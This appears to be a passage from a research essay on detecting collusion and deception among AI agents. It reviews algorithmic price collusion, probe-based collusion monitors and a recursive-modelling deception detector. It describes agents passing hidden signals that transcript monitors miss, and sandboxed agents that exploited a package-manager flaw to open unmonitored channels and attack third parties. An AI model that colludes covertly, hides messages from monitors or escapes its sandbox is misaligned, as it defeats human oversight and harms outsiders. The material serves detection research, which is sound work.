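They note that people usually understand collusion as secretive cooperation at the expense of someone else, and argue that this fits AI systems poorly. It may be hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading algorithm. The distinction between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they don't, may not hold for agents that communicate very differently from us. They instead define collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, which requires neither secrecy nor intent.

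*When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), which studies agents that spread misinformation or cheat on shopping platforms, defines collusion more narrowly, as secret coordination that departs from the designer's rules and aims to subvert the system's goals. The definition also includes tacit coordination that emerges from shared incentives without direct communication. These parts fit together awkwardly, since agents that have merely adapted to one another may not be hiding anything or trying to subvert anything.

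Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a formal definition of collusion between learning agents that is more general than those in earlier work. They model the agents as players in a partially observable stochastic game, where their joint actions change the state of the world over time and each agent sees only part of it. They also test three ways of changing the game to reduce collusion, with theoretical and experimental support. Changing the game suits cases where no single agent intends the harm, because it doesn't require anyone to establish what each agent intended.

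Petrol prices in Germany show what an outcome-based approach can find. Many stations there adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. According to a 2020 study that Hammond and colleagues describe, adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across markets with any competition. They consider this strong evidence that the algorithms learned to collude. A higher margin alone would be weaker evidence, since an algorithm might also raise margins by predicting demand better. Stations without competitors are a useful comparison because they have nobody to collude with.

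Other collective harms involve no cooperation. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook, which neither seller can have wanted. GovSim, a benchmark from 2024, had groups of language-model agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Even the best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. These models are now old, but the problem has the same structure for newer ones, since an agent can try to catch more fish without intending to empty the lake.

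Definitions of collusion would not cover the ten testers either. The testers follow their designer's rules and never coordinate, so the narrow definition excludes them, and calling their behavior cooperation would be a stretch.

*Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* adapts measures that people use against cartels, including sanctions, leniency for whistleblowers, auditing and market design. It lists the attribution problem as an open challenge. Sanctions require an agent to punish, and leniency requires a participant that knows there is something to confess, but auditing and market design can work without either.

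### Searching for an unknown subgroup

Smith and colleagues paired one influencer with one target in their experiments, and they say their results don't cover influence that cascades or is spread over many agents. With more agents, a monitor also has to consider which ones might be working together, and ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more.

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) treats detecting collusion as a statistical problem. The monitor compares the hypothesis that nobody colludes with the hypothesis that some unknown subgroup does. It can use the strongest evidence against any one subgroup or average the evidence over all subgroups. For a single known alternative hypothesis, statisticians can prove which test is best. Rose and colleagues know of no such test for an unknown subgroup and think none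 is likely to exist, because the best choice probably depends on how many agents collude and how clear the signs are.

A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, scores each agent, and the monitor combines the scores. The researchers trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude, then tested them on blackjack games in which players passed card counts through hidden signals. On each of four open-weight models, the method of combining scores that worked best for that model ranked a colluding run above an honest one at least 99% of the time. No method was best across all the tasks, so someone monitoring a new system wouldn't know in advance which one to use. Language models that read the transcripts without examples of such signals could not tell the runs apart, and Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs even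 with examples from the probes' training data.

The probes transferred only partly to environments built by other researchers, where collusion emerged without instructions. In one of them, the agents put their coordination into words in just 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so reading transcripts would have been of little use there.

Rose and colleagues conclude that probes fitted to instructed collusion may not fully capture emergent collusion. One possible explanation is that the probes partly detect that an agent is knowingly carrying out a plan, which would make them similar to an intention-based test. But the environments also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't establish this explanation. A probe might also find nothing in the ten testers, whose internal states could match those of agents doing honest work. By contrast, Rose and colleagues describe *Colosseum* (2026) as a framework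 that measures collusion by regret, which is an outcome.

Transcripts can also omit some of the communication between agents. Rose and colleagues cite a 2026 security incident in which agents confined to sandboxes exploited a flaw in a package manager, built unmonitored communication channels, and used them to coordinate attacks on third parties. A monitor that read only the approved channels would have missed this coordination, whatever definition it applied.

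### Noticing deception without understanding it

The target can also do the detecting. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues study agents that model one another to a limited depth. The simplest agent has no model of its opponent, the next models opponents of the simplest kind, and so on. An agent can't correctly model an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does, so the opponent can exploit it, but the agent can still notice that something is wrong.

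The main example is an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers a share of one unit of money, in steps of 0.1, and the receiver accepts or rejects. If it rejects, both get nothing. The receiver considers three types of sender. One makes random offers, one insists on keeping at least 0.1, and one insists on keeping at least half. The receiver can push either of the last two types to offer more by rejecting low offers. A random sender won't respond to rejection, so the receiver does best to accept anything it offers.

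A deeper sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a high offer, which the receiver would hardly expect from a self-interested sender, and then offers very little. A random sender makes every possible offer with equal probability, so a run of low offers is as likely as any other sequence, and the receiver continues to believe the sender is random. On average, the deceiver keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

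The proposed defence runs two checks against each type of sender the receiver can imagine.

1. *Typical behaviour.* The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type and measures how far a compression program can shrink each one. If the real offers shrink much more or much less than the simulated ones, it rules the type out. Repeating the same low offer compresses too well to look random.
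2. *Expected reward.* The receiver compares its total winnings with what it would have won in simulated games against that type. If the total is unusually high or low, it rules the type out.

Once the receiver has ruled out every type, it concludes that it can't model its opponent and stops acting on its beliefs. In the ultimatum game, it then rejects every offer. This hurts both players, but the deeper sender can foresee the rejections and has a reason to avoid triggering them.

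The defence cut the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still pretended to be random, but had to vary its offers and make some of them generous. The smaller gap did not always leave the receiver better off. Without the defence, the receiver won about 0.1 per round. Against the less demanding deceiver, the best settings doubled this amount and others cut it by more than half. Against the more demanding one, the receiver beat 0.1 only with the loosest settings, because with stricter ones the game soon broke down and left both players with nothing.

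False alarms were common. Against a truly random sender, the receiver's average fell from about 0.5 to about 0.4 even with loose settings. The probability of wrongly ending the game was just under one half with the loosest settings and close to 1 with strict ones. Alon and colleagues themselves call the mechanism overly aggressive.

In the second game, which is zero-sum, chance picks one of two payoff tables, and only the row player may know which. The players see each other's moves but not their payoffs until the end. A row player that reasons one level deeper than the column player acts as though the other table were in use, and the column player responds with a move that loses it 4. A column player that reasons even more deeply recognises the deception and wins 2 per round. A row player with the defence notices that these replies are not typical of any opponent it can model. It can rely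 only on the first check, since the payoffs are hidden. It then switches to the move with the best worst case, the column player adjusts, and both end with 0.

Alon and colleagues define deception as deliberate, but their detector doesn't test for intent. It detects only that the opponent's behaviour or the rewards don't fit any type the agent knows, which they acknowledge could also result from an ordinary modelling error. Not having to establish intent is an advantage for detecting collective harm that no single agent intends. Alon and colleagues say that the same principles apply to more than two agents, though both of their games have two players.

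In the ten-agent illustration, a similar check would find nothing odd in a single component, because the buyer expects five passes from a sound one. It would find something odd over several components. If half of all components are faulty and the buyer sees at least two test results for each, the chance that a component has no reported failure is at most 5/8, so the chance of ten in a row without one is less than 1%. The buyer couldn't tell whether someone was hiding failures, an instruction was sending them elsewhere, or faults were rarer than it had assumed. But it would have a good reason to ask how many tests the agents had run, and for the component with five passes, the answer would reveal the fault.
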